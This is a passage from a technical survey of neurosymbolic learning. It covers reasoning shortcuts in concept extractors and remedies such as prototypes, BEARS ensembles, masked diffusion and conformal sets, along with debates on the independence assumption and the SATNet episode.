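On the six-concept version of the driving task, soft traffic rules raised concept F1 from DeepProbLog's 0.309 to 0.362, about a third of the way to the 0.456 reached by an extractor with full annotations. Making the same rules strict gave an F1 of 0.330.

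The gain was larger on digit sums, where the extractor could assign the two digits to the wrong positions without changing the sum. Adding a rule about the order of the digits, which the researchers had built into the data, raised concept F1 from 0.260 with the other rules alone to 0.498. Much of the improvement still came from the inference layer. When Song and Hoehndorf chose the most probable digits given the rules and the predicted label, F1 rose to 0.915.

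Deleting soft rules at random lowered this score gradually. A wrong rule that favoured a shortcut did more damage, because it pulled the predictions towards the wrong digits.

### Ontologies in the inference layer

In some fields, experts have already written thousands of rules as ontologies. An *ontology* is a formal list of a field's terms and the relations between them. It can state, for example, that a Capricciosa pizza has ham, anchovies, olives and peperonata. *Moose* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues, 2026) compiles ontologies into an inference layer. It uses OWL 2 EL, a restricted language in which biologists wrote the Gene Ontology and clinicians wrote the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT.

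Moose first derives the ontology's consequences. For example, it combines "each digit has a successor" with "the successor of a successor is two higher" to derive that for each digit there is another that is two higher. It then applies the rules to a fixed set of objects, such as two images, and compiles the result into a circuit for weighted model counting. Training maximises the probability of the observed facts, as in DeepProbLog.

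The language can't express that an image must show one of ten digits. If the only observed fact is that the number is even, an extractor can satisfy every rule by predicting no digit. Mashkova and colleagues therefore add rules from outside the language, including one requiring exactly one digit to be present.

They tested Moose on handwritten digits with different kinds of facts in place of labels:

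| Observed facts | DeepProbLog | Moose |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of one digit (even, odd, prime, composite) | 42.1% | 48.1% |
| Second digit is one higher; prime or composite | 38.9% | 74.6% |
| Second digit is two higher; all four properties | 59.6% | 96.1% |

Properties alone can't separate 4, 6 and 8, which are all even and composite, but relations between digits can. The only even prime is 2, so the digit two higher must be 4, the next 6, then 8, then back to 0. Likewise, 9 is the only odd composite digit, so the same relation identifies the other odd digits.

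The relation "one higher" should also determine every digit, since shifting all the readings by the same amount would turn some prime into a non-prime. Yet accuracy was only 74.6%, so a unique solution again didn't ensure that training found it. Without the added rules, accuracy in the two experiments with relations fell to 17.4% and 9.4%, close to guessing.

Mashkova and colleagues also used a published pizza ontology and synthetic images. The training labels named the pizza, and the extractor had to learn the toppings. All four training pizzas had both anchovies and olives, so nothing in the data distinguished the two. Most methods recognised the toppings almost perfectly on familiar pizzas, but on pizzas that broke this pattern, Moose's accuracy per topping was 68.1%.

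The proof checker Lean verified that the compiled circuits match the ontology's logical consequences, but these proofs don't cover what the extractor learns. The experiments involved at most two objects at a time, and compilation became about forty times slower with four, so Moose is far from handling records on the scale of SNOMED CT.

### Penalties that need no annotations

*Reconstruction* adds a second network, the decoder, that must rebuild the image from the predicted concepts. If the extractor maps both 2 and 5 to 4, the decoder can't determine which digit to draw. The decoder also needs information about style, such as slant and thickness, which the extractor supplies through additional outputs. The reconstruction penalty works only if these outputs don't reveal the digit, because otherwise the decoder can draw the right image from the wrong concept.

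At best, reconstruction prevents different digits from being read as the same digit, which leaves 36 of the 60 maps. The guarantee Marconato and colleagues proved is weaker when the extractor processes whole inputs. It only prevents different complete combinations of digits from getting the same prediction. The pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2) can never get the same prediction because their sums differ, so all 60 maps remain.

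*Contrastive learning* trains the extractor to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images. Marconato and colleagues' survey lists it as a remedy. It can help separate the digits, but it compares images only with each other, not with labels. An extractor that consistently swaps 4 and 5 therefore meets the training objective as well as a correct one.

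The *entropy* penalty rewards the extractor for using all concept values equally often across the training set:

penalty = 1 − (1/k) Σ H(p(cᵢ))

Here p(cᵢ) is the average prediction for concept i, and H is its entropy, scaled so that a uniform distribution scores 1. The penalty makes an extractor less likely to classify every digit as one of only three values. It can also do harm, because real concepts are rarely equally common. In the driving data, for example, a red light is a reason to stop 33 times as often as a person is.

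*Smoothing* keeps the extractor from becoming fully certain, for example by mixing its predictions with a uniform distribution. This may delay convergence to a wrong explanation, but it doesn't favor right explanations over wrong ones. Marconato and colleagues note that smoothing also changes which solutions are optimal and may prevent the model from reaching the highest label probability. Researchers have derived bounds on the concept error for smoothed extractors.

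### Concept annotations

The most direct way to make the extractor learn the intended concepts is to annotate some of them and add an ordinary classification loss for them. Annotating every concept in every possible combination rules out every map except the intended one. Partial annotation gives a much weaker guarantee when the extractor processes the whole image at once.

For the car that stops for a red light or a pedestrian, 27 maps fit the labels. Suppose engineers annotate every image that shows a red light and no pedestrian. This fixes the mapping for one of the three combinations that lead to stopping. The other two can each still map to any of the three, so nine maps remain, and some of them map a lone pedestrian to a red light. A network may generalise from the annotated images to similar ones, but the count doesn't guarantee this.

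Annotations can also fail when the count says they should be enough. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the task with only eight different sums, Marconato and colleagues annotated the digits 4 and 9. The 4 determines 6 and 8 through the sums 10 and 12, and these determine 0 and 2. The 9 does the same for the odd digits, so only the intended map is left. The table gives the concept F1 scores, with the same network reading both digits throughout:

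| Addition | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Reconstruction | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Entropy | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.539 |
| Annotations | 0.001 | 0.215 | 0.002 |
| Reconstruction and annotations | 0.019 | 0.615 | 0.002 |
| Entropy and annotations | 0.880 | 0.415 | 0.986 |
| All three | 0.962 | 0.472 | 0.985 |

Scores as low as 0.001 suggest that the extractor hadn't learned even the two annotated digits, so training here failed to find the only remaining solution. The entropy penalty probably helped by pushing training away from solutions that use only a few digits. The semantic loss benefited less, perhaps because its separate label outputs can predict the sum without good concepts.

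On BDD-OIA, annotations clearly improved the concepts:

| Addition to DeepProbLog | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| Entropy | 0.721 | 0.481 |
| Annotations | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| Annotations and entropy | 0.683 | 0.617 |

The entropy penalty did not reduce action F1, but the extractor still predicted a single combination of concepts for all scenes with certain actions. Annotations largely corrected this, except for left turns, where the annotations were poor.

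The annotations are also unreliable because annotators marked pedestrians only if they were the reason for stopping. If people were crossing but the light was also red, annotators may have recorded no pedestrian. An extractor that learned these annotations perfectly would still be unsafe in the ambulance that ignores red lights.

### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, get much more out of a few annotations. Their extractor turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x), called an embedding. The *prototype* m_c of a concept value c is the average embedding of the images annotated with that value. The probability of c depends on how close the new image is to each prototype:

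p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖f(x) − m_c′‖²)

The sum is over all possible values of the concept. If the squared distances to three prototypes are 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

In an ordinary network, the annotated images contribute a separate term to the loss, which thousands of unannotated images can outweigh. With prototypes, the annotated images affect the prediction for every other image, so they influence every update.

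Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that annotating one image per concept value can remove as many shortcuts as annotating every image of that value. The proof assumes that the extractor already separates the values. For example, all images of a 4 must be closest to the same prototype, and no other digit can share it. This assumption rules out merged concepts, so the annotations are needed only to match each prototype to its value.

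In the experiments, this worked well even though nothing enforced the assumption. With one annotated image per digit on MNIST-EvenOdd, concept F1 was 0.96 for DeepProbLog, 0.98 for the semantic loss and 0.95 for Logic Tensor Networks. Ordinary extractors pretrained on the same images, plus more than 150 altered copies, reached 0.39 to 0.55. In the same study, the best combination of the older remedies reached only 0.46 for the semantic loss.

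Prototypes did little better than ordinary pretraining on Kand-Logic, the task with coloured shapes. DeepProbLog scored 0.94 with prototypes, 0.91 with ordinary pretraining and 0.25 without annotations. The prototype method also depends on having an example of every value. The score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one value had no example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

For BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 images with all 21 concepts, which took 2,646 labels instead of the 336,000 needed for the full training set. Concept F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but it varied by 0.13 to 0.15 between runs, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The 2023 study's 0.394 for DeepProbLog came from a different setup, so the scores aren't comparable. The collapse score improved much more clearly, falling from 0.82 to 0.35, although a low score doesn't mean that the concepts are right.

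### Abduction guided by prototypes

Abduction alone cannot distinguish the intended concepts from a shortcut, because both explain every label. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) uses prototypes to guide the choice between explanations.

Their method, Soft-PNet, works as follows:

1. Before training, a solver or generator stores concept combinations that satisfy the rules.
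2. For each training example, the method keeps several combinations that give the observed label.
3. It weights each one by how well it matches the prototypes.
4. It adds up these weights for each concept value and trains the extractor on the result.

Suppose the label is 10 and the images show a 2 and an 8. Nine pairs of digits add up to 10, but the images should be close only to the annotated examples of 2 and 8. Because the stored combinations already satisfy the rules, engineers don't need to write a differentiable loss for each task.

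The table gives digit accuracy with and without this guidance, along with the prototype method trained on the semantic loss:

| Task | Unguided search | Soft-PNet | Prototypes with semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 27.3% | 96.4% | 85.4% |
| Visual Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 31.8% | 98.6% | 98.8% |

The unguided search still classified 75.8% of the Sudoku boards correctly. Soft-PNet took 21.5 seconds per pass through the Sudoku data, about half the time the prototype method with the semantic loss took.

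The MNIST-EvenOdd result also makes the earlier prototype scores look less certain. In this rerun, prototypes with the semantic loss had a concept F1 of 0.83, which varied by 0.20 between runs, whereas Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 0.98 with a variation of 0.01. Galván-López and colleagues attribute the variation to runs that learned shortcuts.

The Soft-PNet paper also tests the effect of removing parts of the system one at a time on Sudoku. Digit accuracy fell to 90.0% without the annotated examples and to 73.0% with only one explanation kept per example, although the paper calls removing the annotated examples the most damaging change. The 73.0% result agrees with the EM-NeSy experiments, where training on only the most probable explanation also did badly. Soft-PNet hasn't been tested on real photographs yet, and the paper lists BDD-OIA as future work.

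### Disentangled extractors

A disentangled extractor can't change how it reads one digit depending on the digit next to it, and this restriction costs no annotations. Marconato and colleagues trained models until 30 runs of each design had almost perfect labels, then counted how many had learned a shortcut:

| Task | Extractor | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
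| Parity of three bits | reads all bits together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity of three bits | disentangled | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sum of two digits | reads both digits together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Sum of two digits | disentangled | 0% | 0% | 0% |

It matters a lot that the training sets contained every combination. With only the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, both kinds of extractor have 60 possible maps, because no digit occurs twice. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves the disentangled extractor with only one map. An extractor that reads both digits together then has 60 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 maps, because it can read each new sum in nine ways, independently of the other sums.

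Shortcuts can remain even when every object is separated. For Kand-Logic, Andolfi and Giunchiglia used an object detector to cut out each object, then used separate networks for shape and colour. Without annotations, the three designs still scored between 0.20 and 0.25 on the concepts.

Driving scenes are harder to divide. Engineers can give each of the 21 concepts its own network, but if every network receives features of the whole scene, the "red light" network can still respond to pedestrians.

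### Renaming concepts after training

If an extractor has only mixed up the concepts' names, engineers can correct its output with a lookup table instead of retraining it. MNIST-EvenOdd has one shortcut of this kind, which swaps each digit with the one five away from it (0 with 5, 1 with 6, and so on). The extractor then gets every digit wrong, but all eight training sums are still right. One annotated image per digit would reveal the swaps, and the table could then reverse them.

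A table that renames the extractor's outputs cannot separate digits that the extractor has merged. In the shortcut that uses only 3, 5 and 7, an output of 3 could mean 0, 1, 5 or 6, and nothing in the output distinguishes them. Since the extractor produces only three different outputs, the table can get at most three of the ten digits right.

Renaming can also become impractical when the extractor has permuted whole combinations. Suppose the car's extractor reports a lone red light as a lone pedestrian, a lone pedestrian as both, and both as a lone red light. No two combinations have merged, but swapping the names "red light" and "pedestrian" doesn't undo the error. Correcting it takes a table with a row for each combination, which means four rows for two concepts and more than two million for 21.

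In the prototype study, the models trained without annotations had mostly merged their concepts. Their collapse scores were between 0.67 and 0.79 on MNIST-EvenOdd, and DeepProbLog's was 0.82 on BDD-OIA. Renaming the concepts could have recovered little on either dataset, and the annotated images needed for renaming could have served as prototypes during training.

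## What is lost when concepts are predicted independently

The remedies in the previous section need extra tasks, rules or annotations, which engineers may not have. Without them, the extractor can't determine which concept map is intended, but it could at least indicate which concepts are uncertain. Most extractors can't do this either, because they give each concept a separate probability. This independence assumption reduces the computation that inference needs, but it rules out predictions such as "either this pair of digits or that one".

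### Two digits that differ

In the XOR task, the label is 1 if two binary digits differ, so an extractor that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every label right. For a pair with label 1, an extractor whose probabilities reflect this ambiguity would give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each.

Under that distribution, each digit has a 50% chance of being a 1. But an extractor with separate outputs of 0.5 produces something else:

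| Pair | Honest distribution | Separate outputs of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Probability of label 1** | 1 | 0.5 |

Training raises the label's probability, which pushes the extractor away from this uncertainty. If the outputs are a and b, the label 1 has probability a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. This is 0.52 when a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and 0.82 when a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. It reaches 1 only if the extractor is certain of one pair. The gradient is zero when both outputs are exactly 0.5, but any slight imbalance between them grows.

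van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained such an extractor 20 times. Every run learned to predict the labels, but 11 runs learned to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, with high confidence. The other nine learned the correct digits, equally confidently. An engineer who saw only the labels and the confidence could not tell the two groups apart.

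### Which kinds of doubt separate outputs can express

In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) proved that any extractor with separate outputs reaches zero loss on an example only if the concepts it is certain of guarantee the label by themselves. Logicians call such a partial assignment an *implicant*. For the car that stops for a red light or a pedestrian, the extractor must be certain of the red light or certain of the pedestrian, and the other concept can then have any probability. It can't reach zero loss by indicating that one of the two is present without indicating which.

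The assumption also changes the shape of the loss. Suppose two digits add up to 8, and the extractor moves gradually from certainty in 3 + 5 to certainty in 5 + 3. Halfway through, separate outputs give each digit an even chance of being a 3 or a 5, so the sum is 8 with probability 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. An extractor that assigns probabilities to whole pairs can make the same move with zero loss throughout. For digit sums, van Krieken and colleagues show that the best solutions under independence are isolated points. They also prove that the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys, only if the rule directly states the values of some concepts and leaves the rest free. These results suggest that training will be difficult, but they don't prove that it gets stuck, because they describe the probabilities for a single input and not the parameters of a network.

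The 2025 paper applies the condition to shortcuts, assuming that each input determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. Each true combination of concepts has a set of combinations to which the competing concept maps could send it. Separate outputs can spread probability over exactly this set only if the set fixes some concepts and contains every combination of the others. In the XOR task, the set for (0, 1) contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). It fails the condition because neither digit is fixed and two of the four combinations are missing. In the car example, the three combinations that lead to stopping also fail. The extractor could still assign probability 1 to a red light and leave the pedestrian uncertain, because only one concept would be in doubt.

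If the input doesn't determine the concepts, a model that predicts them independently may be unable to express the correct probabilities. Suppose a truck hides part of a traffic light, and a driver can tell that either the red or the green lamp is on but not which. Giving each lamp an independent probability of 0.5 would imply a 25% chance that both are on and a 25% chance that neither is.

### The objection about negative examples

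*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* disputes these conclusions. The paper revisits the 2024 study's traffic-light example, in which at most one of two lamps may be on, and uses images of the digits 0 and 1 for lamps that are off and on. The 2024 analysis considered only pictures that obey this rule. The paper objects that a normal training set also contains pictures that break the rule, and that these remove the bias.

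In the experiment, two separate networks learned to identify the lamps' states almost perfectly when trained on 3,200 labelled pairs, including extra pairs that broke the rule by having both lamps on. Without the rule-breaking pairs, the networks predicted that both lamps were off in every picture. A single network that output a probability for each of the four combinations did badly even with the full training set, mapping all the permitted pictures to the same combination.

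An earlier theorem helps explain this collapse. In a network with one linear layer followed by a softmax, when two answers are acceptable, each update increases the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller. For example, if (0, 1) starts at 0.3 and (1, 0) at 0.2, and we treat the logits as freely adjustable, one update with label 1 raises the ratio from 1.5 to about 1.66. Dropping the independence assumption therefore doesn't by itself produce an extractor that stays uncertain.

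van Krieken and colleagues reply that the traffic-light task has no shortcuts for networks that read each lamp separately. A picture that breaks the rule must have both lamps on, which teaches the network what "on" looks like, and the mixed pictures then teach it "off". XOR training also includes both labels, yet neither label reveals which digit is which. Negative examples help only if they settle the meaning of the concepts, so the objection doesn't extend to tasks with shortcuts.

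They compared three extractors on both tasks. One has separate outputs. The joint extractor assigns a probability to each of the four pairs. The sequential extractor reads the first digit and then uses the result as an extra input when reading the second. Each was trained with the ordinary loss and with a loss that rewards an even spread over all combinations consistent with the label:

spread loss = −(1/n) Σ ln(n × p(c | x))

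Here n is the number of consistent combinations, and the sum runs over them. For XOR, this loss is zero if each pair has a probability of 0.5, and it becomes infinite if either probability falls to zero.

The table gives concept accuracy followed by the *expected calibration error*. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. An extractor that is 95% confident and right half the time has an error of 45 points.

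| Extractor | Loss | Traffic lights | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | ordinary | 99.9%, 0.2 | 45.0%, 55.0 |
| Separate outputs | spread | 46.3%, 30.2 | 46.3%, 28.7 |
| Joint | ordinary | 69.3%, 29.7 | 53.6%, 45.0 |
| Joint | spread | 75.7%, 0.8 | 45.6%, 6.6 |
| Sequential | ordinary | 99.9%, 0.1 | 45.0%, 55.0 |
| Sequential | spread | 88.8%, 15.0 | 51.0%, 10.2 |

Label accuracy was above 99% in every case except separate outputs trained with the spread loss, which learned almost nothing. On XOR, predictions stayed uncertain only with both a more expressive extractor and the spread loss.

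No combination did best on both tasks. The spread loss rewards uncertainty even when other training examples could resolve it. On the traffic lights, an even spread over the three permitted lamp combinations gives each lamp a two-thirds chance of being off. An extractor that labels every lamp in those combinations "off" is right for four lamps out of six. If it also reads both lamps correctly in the forbidden combination, and all four combinations are equally common, its overall accuracy is 75%, close to the joint extractor's result. The sequential extractor did better, but only after its designers restricted what it could learn about the first digit while reading the second.

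### BEARS: an ensemble of different shortcuts

Averaging several extractors that disagree is another way to represent doubt. If one extractor assigns probability 1 to (0, 1) and another assigns probability 1 to (1, 0), their average assigns probability 0.5 to each pair and probability 1 to the label 1. Each extractor still predicts the concepts independently, so it can use the usual inference layer, but the average no longer satisfies the independence assumption.

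*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* turns this into a training method. It trains the members one after another, and member t maximises

ln p(y | x) + γ₁ × KL(pₜ ‖ average of p₁ to pₜ) + γ₂ × H(pₜ).

The first term rewards correct labels. The second rewards concept predictions that differ from those of earlier members, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). In the XOR example, the divergence is 0 if the second member repeats the first and 0.69 if it makes the opposite choice. Unlike the entropy penalty in the previous section, H is the entropy of the member's own prediction for a single image. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ need tuning.

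The method rests on a proof that, under the same two assumptions about inputs and labels, any extractor that yields perfect label predictions is a mixture of deterministic concept maps that fit the data. Representing all the uncertainty could take as many members as there are such maps, which is infeasible for the driving task. In the experiments, 5 to 10 members were enough for a large improvement. Training time grows in proportion to the number of members.

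One test used MNIST-Half, in which the digits 0 to 4 appear in only a few sums. The table shows the calibration error of the concepts on a scale from 0 to 1, for familiar sums and for sums that never occurred in training:

| Predictor | Familiar, alone | Familiar, with BEARS | New, alone | New, with BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Semantic loss | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
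| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

An ordinary ensemble, whose members differ without regard to the rules, reduced DeepProbLog's error on familiar sums only to 0.64. Label confidence did not reveal the problem, since its calibration error on familiar sums was at most 0.02 for all three predictors.

In 2024 experiments on BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error for all concepts together from 0.84 to 0.58. For the concepts that determine whether to drive forward or stop, the error fell from 0.75 to 0.14. These results show that the model's confidence became better calibrated, but not that its concepts became more accurate. In a later comparison on MNIST-Half, concept accuracy was about 43% both with and without BEARS.

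### Choosing which concepts to annotate

Better uncertainty can tell engineers where an annotation would help most. A common strategy is to ask for the concept whose prediction has the highest entropy,

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

An XOR extractor that confidently swaps the digits has an entropy near zero for every image, so the strategy cannot use entropy to choose which digits to annotate. An ensemble split between the two readings has an entropy of 0.69 for each digit, and annotating one digit would show which reading is correct.

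The BEARS paper tests this on Kandinsky, a puzzle about coloured shapes. DeepProbLog was first trained with annotations for ten red squares, then requested further annotations for individual objects. When BEARS was used to choose the objects, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. Choosing them by DeepProbLog's own uncertainty did no better than choosing at random, and accuracy levelled off at about 75% with both methods.

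### Unmasking concepts step by step

An ensemble can represent only as many competing explanations as its members cover. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) instead train one network to fill in concepts gradually. Their method adapts *masked diffusion*, in which a network learns to restore hidden parts of an example.

Every concept starts out masked. The network uses the image and any concepts already revealed to estimate each hidden concept separately. The method then draws a value for one or more concepts, reveals them and runs the network again. For an XOR pair with label 1, the first step might give the first digit an even chance of being 0 or 1. If the draw is 1, the network receives that value along with the image and can predict with certainty that the second digit is 0. If the draw is 0, it predicts that the second digit is 1. Each step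 treats the hidden concepts as independent, but the whole process produces (0, 1) and (1, 0) half the time each.

Training has no true concepts to hide, so it has to create its own examples:

1. The current network proposes a concept combination that agrees with the label.
2. The method masks each concept with probability t, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1.
3. The network tries to restore the masked concepts.
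4. The inference layer derives the label from the network's new predictions and compares it with the observed one.

With the masking schedule used in the experiments, the loss is the average over many such draws of

−(1/t) Σ ln p(cᵢ | x, cᵗ) − Σ ln p(yⱼ | x, cᵗ) − H.

Here cᵗ is the partly masked combination. The first sum covers the masked concepts, and the second covers the parts of the label, such as the squares on a route. H is the entropy of the proposals in step 1, and rewarding it keeps the network from always proposing the same explanation. The relative weights of the three terms were critical.

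The second sum consists of weighted model counts with independent concepts, so DeepProbLog's circuits can compute it exactly. For larger problems, the method estimates the sum's gradient from samples. It also draws several proposals in step 1 and keeps the one that violates the fewest parts of the label. To predict a label, it generates several complete concept combinations, applies the rules to each and takes a majority vote. Revealing concepts one at a time takes one step per concept, so the method reveals several at once on large tasks.

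On digit sums, which don't require modelling dependence between concepts, the method performed about as well as the best approximate alternative, with 92.5% accuracy for four-digit numbers and 77.3% for 15-digit numbers. On 30 × 30 Warcraft maps, it found the path with the lowest total weight 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the older method I-MLE.

The next table compares it with DeepProbLog and BEARS on tasks with shortcuts. One of its two versions computes the entropy term only over concepts that agree with the label, which requires a compiled circuit, and the other computes it without using the label. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

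| Task and measure | DeepProbLog | DeepProbLog with BEARS | Diffusion, no circuit for entropy | Diffusion, circuit for entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, concept accuracy | 42.8% | 43.3% | 79.4% | 71.2% |
| MNIST-Half, calibration error | 69.4 | 36.8 | 37.9 | 4.6 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, concept accuracy | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20.3% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, calibration error | 81.0 | 28.8 | 20.9 | 2.6 |
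| BDD-OIA, concept F1 | 0.104 | 0.193 | 0.185 | – |
| BDD-OIA, calibration error | 38.9 | 16.0 | 18.9 | – |

The version that needs a circuit achieved the very low calibration errors, while the version without one produced the results on large maps, so the experiments don't show both advantages in the same system. On the driving scenes, BEARS was slightly better calibrated than the diffusion model but had a lower action F1, 0.608 against 0.617. DeepProbLog had the highest action F1, 0.637.

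The higher concept accuracy on MNIST-Half is harder to explain than the better calibration, because the labels don't favour the intended digits. The higher accuracy also transferred poorly to new sums, and the better version got only 28.3% of them right. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that the sampling approach depends on labels that split into parts, as a route splits into squares. With a single yes-or-no label, the approach gets no partial credit to guide its search.

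### Sets that contain the true concepts

Even well-calibrated probabilities can be hard for users to interpret. *Conformal prediction* replaces them with a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) extends it to concepts and labels that have to obey the same rules. Its method, COCOCO, works on a predictor that has already been trained.

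The method needs a separate set of annotated examples for calibration. Each example's score is one minus the probability the predictor gave to the true answer. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new image, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. The method does this for the labels and for each concept.

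The rules then remove answers that don't fit together. Suppose the possible digits are 1 or 7 for the first image and 5 or 6 for the second, and the possible sums are 11, 12 and 13. No pair adds to 11, and pairs beginning with 1 give sums outside the label set. That leaves (7, 5) and (7, 6), with the sums 12 and 13. Bortolotti and colleagues proved that one such revision is enough to make the two sets consistent.

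If K is correct, the revision never removes the true concepts and label when both original sets contain them. With a 5% error rate for each set, both remain at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds whatever the shape of the data distribution, but the calibration examples and the new image must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Moving from the car to the ambulance could break this condition. The guarantee is also an average over images, so the rate may not reach 90% for scenes with pedestrians. If K is wrong, the guaranteed rate falls in proportion to how often the rules fail to recover the truth.

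The guarantee still holds under reasoning shortcuts, but the sets get larger. If an XOR extractor has swapped 0 and 1, it gives the true digit a probability near zero in every calibration example, so the threshold rises until nearly every set contains both digits. If the label set contains only 1, the rules then leave the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), an either-or answer that separate probabilities couldn't express.

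Calibration requires concept annotations, although different examples can supply different concepts. The basic construction also needs more calibration data when there are many concepts. To limit the joint error to 10% over 21 concepts, each concept may err in only about 0.5% of cases, and excluding anything at that rate takes at least 209 calibration examples per concept. COCOCO can avoid splitting the error by using *e-values*, a different measure of statistical evidence, which also let users limit the size of the sets. In tests with DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks on eight image and text datasets, it kept coverage high and set sizes under control, even when some rules were incorrect or incomplete.

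### Independence as a modelling choice

Marra and colleagues point out that even DeepProbLog can represent dependent concepts. Its basic random facts are independent, but its rules can make concepts depend on a shared cause. For XOR, a programmer could add a hidden fact with probability 0.5 and write that the pair is (1, 0) if the fact is true and (0, 1) if it is false, so that the two digits always differ. But standard benchmarks supply a fixed program without such facts, and the results about independence apply to any predictor that uses such a program. Adding hidden facts also enlarges the formula, and their number limits how many alternatives the predictor can represent.

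Semantic probabilistic layers can already use mixtures of independent predictions, as an earlier section described. Graphical models go further by letting concepts influence one another directly. A simple version gives each concept a score and each pair of concepts another:

p(c | x) = exp(Σ sᵢ(cᵢ) + Σ sᵢⱼ(cᵢ, cⱼ)) / Z

For XOR, a large penalty on equal digits would produce the even split between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The 21 driving concepts have 210 pairs, so the network needs far fewer outputs than if it scored all two million combinations. But the normalizing constant Z is still a sum over the weights of all those combinations, and computing it exactly can be intractable.

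Neural extensions of graphical models reduce this computation in different ways. Relational Neural Machines approximate the likelihood locally and relax the search for the best assignment. Other methods train with the *pseudo-likelihood*, which avoids Z by predicting each variable from the others, then use an exact solver for the final prediction. Marra and colleagues report that this approach scales to proteins with several thousand interacting amino acids. But in its basic form, the pseudo-likelihood requires the values of the other variables during training. Known protein sequences provide these values, while a predictor with hidden concepts would first have to infer them from the labels and the rules.

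## Concept bottleneck models and SATNet: when the inference layer is learned too

Every design so far needs an expert to write the rules, but for some tasks nobody can. For example, radiologists can list the signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray but would struggle to write a formula that turns those signs into a severity grade. In such cases, the inference layer can learn its rules from data. The labels then have to determine both the concepts and the rules.

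### Learned rules, with and without annotated concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays with a four-level severity grade and 11,788 bird photographs. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same tasks, with ten clinical concepts for the X-rays and 112 visual concepts, such as wing colour, for 200 bird species.

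The inference layer is usually linear, so it multiplies each concept by a learned weight and adds up the results. For the car that stops for a red light or a pedestrian, it could compute 2 × red light + 2 × pedestrian − 1 and stop if the result is positive. The weights show how much each concept contributes. But a linear layer can't represent XOR or parity, so such tasks need additional weights for combinations of concepts.

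These models normally train on annotated concepts, with the loss

label loss + λ × concept loss.

The 2021 study set λ to 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The X-ray annotations describe individual images, but the bird annotations are the same for every photograph of a species. An extractor can match the bird annotations by recognising the species and listing its usual features, even those the photograph doesn't show.

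Other systems learn both concepts and rules from the labels. In *Deep Symbolic Learning* (Daniele et al., 2022), an extractor assigns each image an unnamed symbol, and a truth table lists a label for every combination of symbols. Training adjusts both which symbols the extractor assigns and the labels in the table. The system performed about as well as predictors that were given the rules.

This can work on digit sums because the labels are informative. If the extractor gave 3 and 4 the same symbol, the table would have a single entry for both 3 + 3 and 4 + 4, which have different sums. The extractor therefore has to give each of the ten digits a different symbol, and if the training set contains every pair, the labels determine every entry in the table.

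### The SATNet episode

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) reported an early success at learning rules from images, which turned out to depend on hidden annotations. It introduced a network layer that learns logical rules by solving a relaxed version of MAXSAT, the problem of satisfying as many of a set of logical conditions as possible. The conditions are the layer's adjustable parameters. For Sudoku, the layer uses 729 true-or-false variables, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 81 cells.

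SATNet learned Sudoku from 9,000 puzzles and their solutions, without being told the rules. It solved 98.3% of the test puzzles when the filled cells were given as numbers, and 63.2% in the visual version, where a neural network first had to read handwritten digits. The visual result seemed to show that one system could learn to read digits and solve Sudoku at the same time.

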